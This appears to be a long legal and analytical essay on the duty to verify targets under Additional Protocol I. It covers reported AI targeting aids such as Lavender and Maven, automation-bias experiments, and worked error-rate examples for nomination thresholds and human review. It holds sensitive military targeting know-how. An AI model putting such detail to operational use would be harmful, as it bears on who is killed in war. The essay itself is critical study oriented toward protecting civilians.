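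The attacker's best defence is that the law judges commanders by the means they have. Algeria made this explicit when it joined Additional Protocol I, in a declaration reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization that refers to measures that are feasible given "the information and means available at the time". Neither this wording nor the more common definition has an exception for shortages that were somebody's fault. The rule is also fair to the officer. A major who is given five analysts and a three-year-old database chose neither, and a court that judged him by the staff he should have had would be punishing him for a decision others made in the capital.

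Under an old principle, however, people may not rely on their own neglect. The New Zealand Defence Force takes this principle from the Hostages Trial, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals for crimes in the Balkans. The tribunal held that a commander has the power to demand adequate reports, and that one who fails to do so is "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". The tribunal was discussing reports of what was happening within a general's command, so the case is not a direct precedent on targeting. The New Zealand manual nevertheless cites the case in its rules on precautions, which also forbid commanders to ignore information or refrain from looking at it. Under the manual, commanders will be judged by what they knew "or could reasonably have found out".

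Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf go further in a passage of their commentary on the Protocol that Sari quotes. They describe a continuing obligation to give "high priority" to collecting, collating, evaluating and disseminating timely target intelligence. On this view, the duty starts long before anyone proposes a particular strike, and an army that lets its database go out of date is already neglecting it. Including dissemination is sensible, because correct information is useless if it stays in another agency's files. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals support at least part of this view. They require sufficiently current intelligence for every target on an approved list and continual reassessment until the attack. Yoram Dinstein, another commentator, says staff should collate and interpret the information just before the attack.

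Giving intelligence "high priority" is not a measurable standard. An army could do so and still have too little intelligence, and the standard does not specify how many analysts are enough. It is more useful for identifying obvious neglect, such as using a target entry that no one has reviewed for years.

The most ambitious argument comes from Kimberley Trapp's 2013 book chapter on compliance with the Protocol in the information age. She starts from the premise that what is feasible depends on a party's technology and resources. In a passage Marchant quotes, she writes that a party that could do more "cannot get away with implementing the lowest common denominator of precautions" merely because its enemy has less. Sari reports that Trapp derives from this a systemic obligation on states to develop the information-gathering capabilities they need, in proportion to their resources.

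Feasibility should not depend only on the equipment in the field, because a wealthy government could then reduce its legal duties to civilians by declining to buy drones or train analysts.

One difficulty, however, is that states have accepted a weaker duty. The German manual contains no general obligation to use precision-guided weapons, although it says that in some situations an attacker cannot comply with the law without them. The UK manual likewise treats unguided bombs as lawful while stating that new technology changes the standard for choosing munitions. Both positions concern weapons, but they suggest that governments more readily accept higher demands on equipment they own than a duty to acquire more. Quéguiner's view, that there is no obligation to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, fits this practice better than Trapp's.

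The other difficulty is equality between the parties. *On a Differential Law of War* (2011), a response to Gabriella Blum's essay of the same title, restates the premise that the same rules bind both sides whatever their power and capabilities. Blum (2011) had asked whether stronger parties should carry heavier obligations, as richer countries do under climate and trade agreements. She reached no definite answer, partly because much depends on whether weaker enemies would abuse the stronger side's extra restraints. Trapp can reply that she applies one rule to everybody and that only its results differ. That reply works well for equipment a state already has. But a duty to build capacity according to national wealth looks more like the climate agreements, and it is hard to see how a court would decide which satellites a country should have bought.

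On balance, a general legal duty to acquire capacity is not established. But the answer for most self-created shortages does not depend on such a duty, because an attacker usually controls how many attacks it makes, whatever its budget. An army with five analysts may lawfully fight a war. If it can properly examine only 30 targets a day, it can attack 30 and leave the others until the next day, unless delay would be a serious military disadvantage. This follows from the New Zealand rule that a commander may have to suspend an attack because a target has not been verified.

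The military reasons for a fast tempo deserve some weight. Striking many air defence sites in one night may preserve surprise and save aircrews, whereas spreading the strikes over a week would give the enemy time to move. But an attacker who plans such an opening attack also chooses its date, and can verify most of the fixed targets beforehand. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, as Marchant quotes it, the attacker should take identification measures "in good time". If an army has had months to prepare, the time it had for checks should reasonably include those months, not just the hours after the aircraft took off.

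A quota is harder to defend as a reason for skipping a check. The number of targets struck is not a military advantage in itself, and a commander who has to meet a quota has an incentive to accept targets supported by weak intelligence. If the quota has a military purpose, such as keeping a brigade from regrouping, the attacker should rely on that purpose and show that each target serves it.

Staff cuts and neglected databases, which both became issues for the United States after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, usually have no tactical justification. They save money or reflect other priorities. Cost has some bearing on what is practicable, since every government has a budget. But a state that drops a check it used to make, while keeping up the same rate of attack, has already shown that the check was feasible. It then has to explain why the check stopped being feasible, which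 is a heavier burden than that of a state that never had the capacity.

### What commanders owe and what the state owes

Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve once we ask whose conduct is being judged. The commander's duty depends on what he could do with the authority he had. He may be unable to hire analysts, but he can usually ask for another image, postpone the strike or tell his superiors that the staff cannot keep up.

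According to Voss, commanders with influence over the intelligence process should ensure that collection is properly organized, that analysts work rigorously and state their level of confidence, and that there is a way to obtain more information. Before approving a target, commanders should know what it is, what it does for the enemy, where it is and when someone last located it, how to identify it, what an attack would do to civilians, and how certain the analyst is and why. If they do not have the answers, they must press for them. Voss accepts that collecting more information may not be feasible, in which case the commander has to make a reasonable decision based on what is available.

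A commander who does not understand intelligence may also mistake an unfamiliar check for an impossible one. In one of Voss's examples, an object in an image is too blurry to identify. The commander could request electronic intelligence, which might detect emissions from the same coordinates and match them to a known military radar. Radio emissions would not reveal an apartment building next door, so the commander may need imagery as well. The commander does not have to be an expert in either method but has to know enough to request it. Voss writes mainly about the US armed forces, which have an unusually wide choice of sources. A small army would often have to stop checking sooner.

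The state is in a different position because it decides things the commander has to accept: how many analysts to employ, who maintains the target database and how fast the campaign should go. It is also responsible under the Protocol for the acts of its armed forces. A commander who did his best with a bad database may have a good personal defence, but the state may have none. Marchant similarly suggests that the state could be liable for the timing of the 1999 bridge attacks even if no individual was.

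Victims have found this difficult to establish in court. Families from Varvarin sued Germany. Its aircraft had not bombed the bridge, but they had allegedly flown reconnaissance for the target list. The appeal court in Cologne found no wrongful act attributable to Germany, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the result. When the Constitutional Court ended the litigation in 2013, it criticized the Federal Court of Justice for leaving too much to the military's judgement, and held that the choice of targets was a legal question that courts could fully review. The families' defeat does not mean that courts must accept whatever a government considers feasible.

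If the two duties are separated too neatly, the commander can blame the ministry for the missing analysts, and the ministry can answer that it did not plan the attack. The most reasonable solution is to assess each constraint at the level where somebody had the power to remove it. A pilot may rely on a shortage that headquarters created, but neither headquarters nor the state may do so. No tribunal has laid this down as a general rule, but it is consistent with the Eritrea–Ethiopia award, in which the Claims Commission accepted that Eritrea had few experienced airmen and still held the state liable for the lack of care at Mekele.

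### Does AI free time for checking?

Supporters of decision-support AI argue that it will give staff more time. If software can search footage and assemble a target folder in minutes, staff can spend the hours saved on "tactical patience", meaning waiting and watching before using force. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, report this argument but think it oversimplifies how targeting works.

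Some checks, such as observing the pattern of life in Kabul, cannot be hurried. Officers also come to understand a situation by planning, so those who receive a finished recommendation may know less than those who spent a day producing one. Adding the saved time at the end of the process does not fully replace what they would have learned. Waiting also lets supporting units move into position and gives civilians a chance to take shelter or leave. Faster analysis helps with these only if the attacker actually waits.

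The ICRC accepts that collecting information faster and more widely could help people make decisions that reduce the risk to civilians. An analyst who no longer has to label vehicles by hand can use that time to check whether one of them is a school bus.

The opposite concern is that armed forces will use the saved time to attack more targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025) partly support this concern in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that the software is now involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort human oversight. This is a good reason to doubt that staff will automatically use the saved time for scrutiny, but it does not show that AI only adds strikes. Showing that would require figures on how long staff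 spent on each target before and after they had the software.

The ten analysts from the earlier example show why both outcomes are possible. Suppose they spend two hours on each target, 90 minutes assembling the folder and 30 minutes checking it, and new software cuts the assembly to 15 minutes.

| Targets handled per day | Minutes per target | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60, without the software | 120 | 30 |
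| 60, with the software | 120 | 105 |
| 160, with the software | 45 | 30 |
| 240, with the software | 30 | 15 |

The software saves 75 minutes per target in each of the last three rows. If the headquarters keeps to 60 targets a day, the checking time per target more than triples. At 160 a day, each target gets as much checking time as it did without the software, but there are more chances to make a mistake. If 5% of the approved targets were in fact civilian, the expected number of such errors would rise from three a day to eight. At 240 a day, each target gets half the original checking time.

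Stewart and Hinds's doubts about the quality of the saved time apply even to the second row, so the analysts gain at most 105 minutes. But the largest differences in the table come from the number of targets, which the commander or his superiors decide. If they choose 240 without a pressing military reason, they will struggle to argue afterwards that there was time for only fifteen minutes of checking.

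## How reliable are AI targeting aids and the people who review their output?

Extra review time protects civilians only if the reviewer can spot the software's mistakes. How often reviewers do so depends on how often the software is wrong and how readily they disagree with it. Armed forces publish little about either. Outsiders' knowledge of the systems comes mostly from journalists, and their knowledge of reviewers comes mostly from experiments with civilian participants.

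### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The most detailed public account of an AI targeting aid in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They said the army gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics these people shared, searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated those residents from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

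The characteristics are proxy features, which do not themselves make someone targetable but are taken as signs of a trait that does. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar "target machine", such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones or addresses often. Such signs probably become less reliable once a war begins, because people who have fled their homes also change addresses and borrow phones.

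The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, B., said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The army assumed that a female target was a mistake because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

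A second system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb it. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. The organization considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which a check for a male voice would not catch.

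### Israel's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the *Guardian*, they denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

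An Israeli officer's public remarks are difficult to reconcile with the denial that any system makes such predictions. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a presentation about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. +972 Magazine obtained footage in which he explained that his staff rank the results and choose a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system based on the same technology. But the officer also stressed that people make the final decisions, and because he spoke before the war, his talk is not evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed names during it.

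The two accounts of how targets were reviewed may both be partly true, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. The officers also differ on dates. Some said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, but another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. It is therefore unclear how many people the army attacked after only the 20-second check.

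*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems. There is strong evidence that Israel had software for scoring people. The allegations of 90% accuracy, 20-second reviews and a single check are serious and come from people who say they were there, but nobody outside the military has been able to test them.

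### What a 10% error rate would mean

If the sample was accurate, about 10% of Lavender's nominations, or roughly 3,700 of 37,000, were in fact civilians. This percentage is its false discovery rate. Emelie Andersin infers in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

The same list would have a much lower false positive rate, which is the share of all civilians assessed who are wrongly classified as targets. Gaza has over two million civilians, so 3,700 mistakes would be less than 0.2% of them. A vendor could truthfully say that the software clears more than 99% of civilians, but an officer deciding whether to approve a name needs to know that one name in ten is wrong.

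What staff counted as correct is a bigger problem with the 10% figure than the size of their sample. If they checked 300 people, for example, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%, allowing for chance alone. But they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

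The rating threshold also changed. B. said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when it didn't have enough targets, and that a lower threshold brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold does not establish the error rate at a lower one, so 3,700 may be too low for the list at its longest.

Checking that the target was male could have removed only some of these errors. Suppose 10 out of 100 nominations are wrong and half of those 10 are women, a generous assumption. The check removes five names and leaves 95, five of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 5%. In practice it probably fell by less, because the typical mistakes the officers described would often involve men: police, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

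### What Maven does

The main American system, Maven Smart System, grew out of the Project Maven programme described earlier. It mainly detects objects and helps staff plan strikes on them, whereas Lavender reportedly rated people using data about their lives. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software, built by the data company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data.

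When a computer-vision model detects a possible target in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it. The user can confirm or reject the label. If the user confirms it, the system compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need. The user then selects one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have more recently let users ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action.

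A spokesperson for Central Command told the journalist Katrina Manson that its AI tools generate "points of interest", a term for everything that comes before a decision to target. Manson, interviewed in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), said the term covers a possible target's location, elevation and description. The military says AI helps develop targets but does not decide what to shoot at.

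CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. This is the best-known measure of Maven's performance. It shows a large gain in productivity but does not show how many of the targets were correct. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this.

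### How accurate is Maven?

Accounts of Maven's early performance differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East. Manson's book gives a much worse picture of the first deployments, including one in Somalia. Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, and that special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the software because they found it useless. The early models mistook trees for people and, in one case, a cloud for a school bus.

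Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time. Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions such as snow. One likely reason is that much of its training imagery showed deserts.

Computer vision has improved considerably since these figures were produced, and CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven has too. But neither CSIS nor Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a newer accuracy figure than the 60%. Their numbers cover speed, users and targets struck. Manson points out that algorithms tend to become less accurate over time, a problem known as drift, so a new figure would also need updating.

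Even the 2024 comparison does not separate false positives from false negatives, the distinction that matters most to civilians. It gives only overall success rates, 60% for the AI and 84% for the analysts.

A detection can also be correct and still contribute to a wrongful death. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a survivor, Barakat, who said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Barakat lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was treating it as hostile, which a higher detection rate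 would not have prevented.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. American strikes and civilian deaths both rose afterwards, although policy changes contributed, according to the Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. The increase in deaths is weak evidence that Maven made targeting less accurate, since more strikes will usually kill more civilians even if each is as careful as before. It is a better reason to doubt claims that Maven has already made war safer for civilians.

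### Experiments on overtrust

One American officer, whom Kraus quotes from Manson's book, described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been right each time. Experiments are useful here because researchers know when the advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it anyway.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to targeting. Participants imagined they were operating an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then one of the images again without its mark. They had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants, who did not know its advice was random, could change their minds. When it disagreed, participants reversed their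 decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. In a second experiment, making the robot look more human increased trust only modestly.

The design made it hard for participants to be confident, because the images disappeared in under a second and they could not look again. Deferring to a second observer would have been sensible if that observer had been reliable. The result is most relevant to reviewers who must decide quickly without seeing the underlying evidence, and less relevant to analysts who can replay the footage.

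Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make staff more trusting of AI.

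*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an older experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a good but imperfect computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to prompt them, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it told them to do something wrong, they followed its instruction about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it and the researchers had said those instruments were always right. This result is more troubling than that of the drone experiment, because the students had the correct information in front of them.

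### Do the results apply to trained staff?

Students lack an intelligence analyst's training, so they are less able to recognize bad advice. They also have less reason to resist it, because nobody dies if they are wrong. The percentages from these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often military staff approve bad targets.

Professional experience does not remove the problem, however. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues put professional pilots in a flight simulator with automated systems that sometimes failed. The pilots also overlooked failures and acted on false indications, and some remembered seeing confirming signals that had not appeared. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to create that feeling had no significant effect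 on performance. This suggests that a rule making the officer responsible for the final decision may not by itself make the officer check more carefully.

Military staff also work under pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to produce more targets. Former US officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the software used in the Iran war had largely done what it was programmed to do, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Fatigue and pressure could make trained staff perform worse than the experiments suggest, though their training could also make them perform better. An experiment in which serving analysts reviewed real nominations at their normal pace, with known errors planted among them, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

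Trained people can also trust a machine too little. The troops in Somalia who disconnected Maven were reacting sensibly to software that was usually wrong, but operators who have given up on a system will also miss its correct warnings. B.'s unit, by contrast, checked Lavender's output at first and stopped once the system seemed to be "getting it right". Both groups formed a general impression of the software and applied it to every case. With a system that is right nine times in ten, this habit usually gives the right result, but it fails the people the system wrongly identifies, whom the review is supposed to protect.

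Reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer looking for the occasional civilian on a list of real militants faces a similar difficulty, which gets worse as the software improves and errors become rarer. Letting people correct their last answer is a partial remedy. Later research found that many of these misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see, and that people caught them when they had that chance.

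### How often do people err without AI?

None of this shows that an armed force would do better without the software. The analysts who outperformed Maven in 2024 still got 16% of their identifications wrong. NATO staff were using maps and a database, without AI, when they mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Azmat Khan's investigation for the *New York Times*, compared the Pentagon's own assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria with evidence from the places that were hit. The Pentagon had found misidentification in only 4% of its cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. These are shares of strikes that had harmed civilians, so they do not measure how often strikes in general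 hit the wrong target. Some of the later strikes may also have involved Maven. Still, the gap suggests that people misidentify targets considerably more often than their own organization notices, which makes it hard to establish a human error rate to compare with a machine's.

People have weaknesses that software does not share. During one operation, Manson said, US forces were about to strike when a farmer walked across the field. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, but the AI had spotted him very quickly, and the strike was called off in time. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so some of it was never reviewed. B., arguing for Lavender, said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

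The early results in Somalia and the 2024 figures contradict a member of the Maven team who went further and told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another member blamed the 2021 drone strike in Kabul on resistance at Google that had delayed the use of Maven on drone cameras. He may be partly right. The US Air Force's inspector general later found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, and a model trained to find people might have drawn attention to that child. But the Americans had been following the driver for hours, believing he was carrying a bomb. He was an aid worker carrying water, and software that correctly labelled his car as a white Toyota would not have corrected their mistake.

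## Where can mistakes be caught, and how is a further check weighed against its cost?

As the Kabul strike showed, a check protects civilians only from the kinds of mistake it can reveal, so a deployer has to know where mistakes arise before choosing checks. Wolf divides targeting with decision-support AI into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because an error at any of them can lead to an attack on a civilian. Wolf focuses more on what a deployer can do before a nomination reaches the operator who approves it, whereas earlier writers concentrated on the operator.

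### The stages of a nomination

Suppose an army is fighting a militia in a city of a million people. The militia's fighters wear ordinary clothes, and the army wants software to help find them.

The army starts with legal qualification, which means deciding whom it may lawfully attack. It can decide this for one person at a time or for a whole class, such as all active members of the militia's armed wing who are not wounded or captured. Wolf concentrates on classes and sees little sign that states want AI to make this decision. A mistake about a class affects everyone in it. If the lawyers wrongly include the militia's schoolteachers, software that identifies teachers more reliably will lead to more of them being attacked.

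The army then chooses how to classify residents as fighters or non-fighters. It could use analysts alone or analysts with software. If the analysts would make fewer mistakes on their own, relying on them is itself a precaution, though a slow one. Wolf adds that software is not inherently less accurate. To choose well, the army needs error rates for both methods, but armed forces often know little about their own staff's mistakes.

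The army then chooses the features that will count as signs of a fighter, such as calls to known militia phones, and only after that does the software classify people. Wolf treats an error in the classification itself as a malfunction, in which the software flags someone who does not show the chosen features, perhaps because it has merged two people's phone records. Engineers can fix such a fault, but they cannot fix a badly chosen feature in the same way, because the software is then doing what the army asked.

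A human operator then confirms or rejects each nomination, and Wolf describes two ways to do this. In a "plausibility test", the operator looks at some of the underlying data and judges whether the nomination seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in the time available. The operator can instead check a feature that the software has not used, as in the reported check that Lavender's targets were male. This is often the better safeguard, because an operator who rereads the same data may repeat the software's mistake. But the new feature helps only if it distinguishes the people the software typically misidentifies from real fighters.

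In the last stage, identification and location, the army has to find the person whose name is on the list. Ordinary procedures rarely require both classification and identification. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform doesn't need to know his name, and a sniper waiting for a particular commander already knows the commander is a target. When software picks names out of records, the army has to do both. It might classify a man by his phone records, recognize him on a street camera and locate him by his handset, and it could make a mistake at each step.

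With facial recognition, the risk of error at this last stage depends on how the check is designed. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, distinguishes verification, which compares one face with one stored image, from identification, which compares a face with everyone in a database. Confirming that an expected man has arrived at a door takes one comparison, while searching a crowd for anyone on a list of thousands takes many, and each could produce a false match. Dust, poor light and distance make errors more likely.

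Wolf's scheme lacks a separate stage for collecting data and keeping it current, whereas Sari's account of verification begins with gathering information and assessing its reliability. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) applies Wolf's stages to the strike on the Iranian school and, assuming that AI was involved, places the failure at classification. But software can work as designed and still misclassify a building because the building's record is out of date, and in that case the useful check is on the record.

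### How proxy features work

Some features are themselves the facts that make a person targetable. If the army may attack people because they are carrying munitions for the militia, and a camera can detect this, the software is using what Wolf calls a legally determinative feature. More often the software must rely on proxy features, which only tend to accompany the fact that matters. Even a uniform is a proxy. A soldier is targetable because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is good evidence of that as long as those forces require their members, and only their members, to wear it.

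Militia members in ordinary clothes show no single sign as reliable as a uniform, so the software combines many weak signs. In Wolf's illustration, which uses ten, a person who shows only one is barely more likely than anyone else to be a fighter, but the probability is 90% for a person who shows all ten. With nine, it might be 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. A feature can also lower the probability. If the militia has almost no female fighters, learning that a person with a high score is a woman might reduce the probability from 90% to 0.1%.

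*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that many coincidences together can be innocent. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 traits, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance that this person matches 15 traits picked in advance is far below one in a billion billion billion. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 of every million innocent people. An innocent person matches five traits on average, and in a large population some will match 15 by chance.

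Pollanen's model treats the traits as independent, which they seldom are. A family that flees its home may change its address, phones and contacts in the same week. Pollanen finds that such correlation makes false alerts more common. Targeting software also weighs traits in more complicated ways than counting matches, so the figures illustrate the problem rather than estimate any real system's error rate.

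False alerts can also be far more common in some groups than in others. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people under a system that monitors 100 traits and flags anyone with three matches. In one neighbourhood, each trait has a 0.5% chance of matching; in the other, which is more heavily monitored, the chance is 2%. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, 23 times as many. In a war, the people with the most matches may be those whose lives the fighting has disrupted most, or who live beside the militia and cannot avoid dealing with it.

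### What a stricter threshold does

The army must also decide how many of the features a person must show before the software nominates them. In Wolf's hypothetical example, if the army required every feature, only one nomination in a hundred would be wrong, but it would miss half of the fighters. If it accepted people who show 90% of the features, it would find more fighters but also nominate more civilians.

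Andersin describes the same trade-off in facial recognition. Both error rates therefore depend on the threshold as well as the software, and an officer can change them in an afternoon by moving the threshold alone.

Raising the threshold protects some people more than others. If Pollanen's system required six matches instead of three, false alerts would fall from 1,400 to about one in the lightly monitored neighbourhood, and from 32,300 to about 1,700 in the other. Both neighbourhoods would be much safer, but almost all the remaining false alerts would be in the second. An army that knows this can require extra evidence before it acts on nominations from there.

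### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

As the Lavender figures showed, the false positive rate (the share of civilians who are nominated) can differ greatly from the false discovery rate (the share of nominees who are civilians). The literature often doesn't distinguish between them.

Wolf correctly defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a system misclassifies people who are not targets. But his examples, such as a system in which two out of ten nominations are wrong, describe false discovery rates, which measure the share of nominations that are wrong. Andersin reports that live facial recognition by British police had an average "false recognition rate" of 95%. This must be a share of the matches, since otherwise the cameras would have flagged nearly every passer-by. Andersin also calculates that a false positive rate of 0.1% in a group of 200,000 people would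 produce 2,000 mistakes, but the correct figure is 200. These errors do not undermine either writer's legal argument, but a commander who made them could misjudge the danger of a system by a factor of ten or more.

Pollanen gives a formula that connects the two rates:

false discovery rate = nq / (rs + nq)

Here n is the number of innocent people screened, q the false positive rate, r the number of real targets and s the share of those targets that the system flags. The result depends on the number of real targets, which engineering cannot change. Pollanen warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, an error in criminal trials in which people hear that a test rarely flags the innocent and conclude that anyone it flags is probably guilty.

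### A worked example

The table uses hypothetical figures for the same city of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 of whom are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. Reviewers then catch half of the wrong nominations and mistakenly reject 5% of the fighters. The table also shows a stricter threshold, at which the software flags 70% of the fighters and 0.2% of the civilians, and the reviewers perform equally well.

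| | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the city | 20,000 | 980,000 | 98% |
| Nominated, original threshold | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Left after review | 17,100 | 4,900 | 22% |
| Nominated, stricter threshold | 14,000 | 1,960 | 12% |
| Left after review | 13,300 | 980 | 7% |

At the original threshold, 35% of the people on the list are civilians, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. A fighter is 90 times as likely as a civilian to be listed, but the city has 49 civilians for every fighter, so the odds that a listed person is a fighter are 90 to 49, or a little under two to one.

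If the same software were used in a city of the same size with only 2,000 fighters, it would correctly nominate 1,800 people and wrongly nominate 9,980. About 85% of the list would then be civilian, even though the software was just as good at telling fighters from civilians. An army that moves a system to another front, or keeps using it after most of the fighters have left, cannot assume that the share of wrong nominations will stay the same.

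Review improves the list at the original threshold, but more than one name in five is still wrong. If the army then locates these people by phone and finds the wrong person one time in ten, only about 70% of its strikes will hit a fighter it meant to hit.

The main drawback of review is the time it takes. Reviewing all 27,800 nominations takes about 154 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 4,633 hours at ten minutes each. Ten analysts working twelve hours a day could finish the short review in a day and a half, but the long one would take 39 days. The example assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors in both cases, though they should be expected to catch fewer in 20 seconds than in ten minutes.

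The stricter threshold also reduces this work, because it produces only 15,960 nominations, which the analysts could review in about 22 days at ten minutes each. They might catch a smaller share of the errors, because people tend to overlook rare things. But even if they caught none, the list would contain fewer civilians than the original list does after review.

### Wolf's test of feasibility

Wolf derives a test from the humanitarian and military considerations in the accepted definition of "feasible". He takes the main humanitarian consideration to be the number of civilians whom a check would save from death or injury, and the military considerations to be what the check costs. A precaution is feasible, on this view, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost. (His own sentence refers to the costs "of not taking it", which must be a slip.)

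One merit of the test is that it requires more checking when errors are more common. Wolf imagines a better set of features that would halve the number of wrong nominations but take longer to compute. If two nominations in ten are wrong, the improvement keeps 100 civilians off every list of 1,000 names. If one in a hundred is wrong, it keeps five off. The army might have to accept the delay for the less accurate system but not for the more accurate one.

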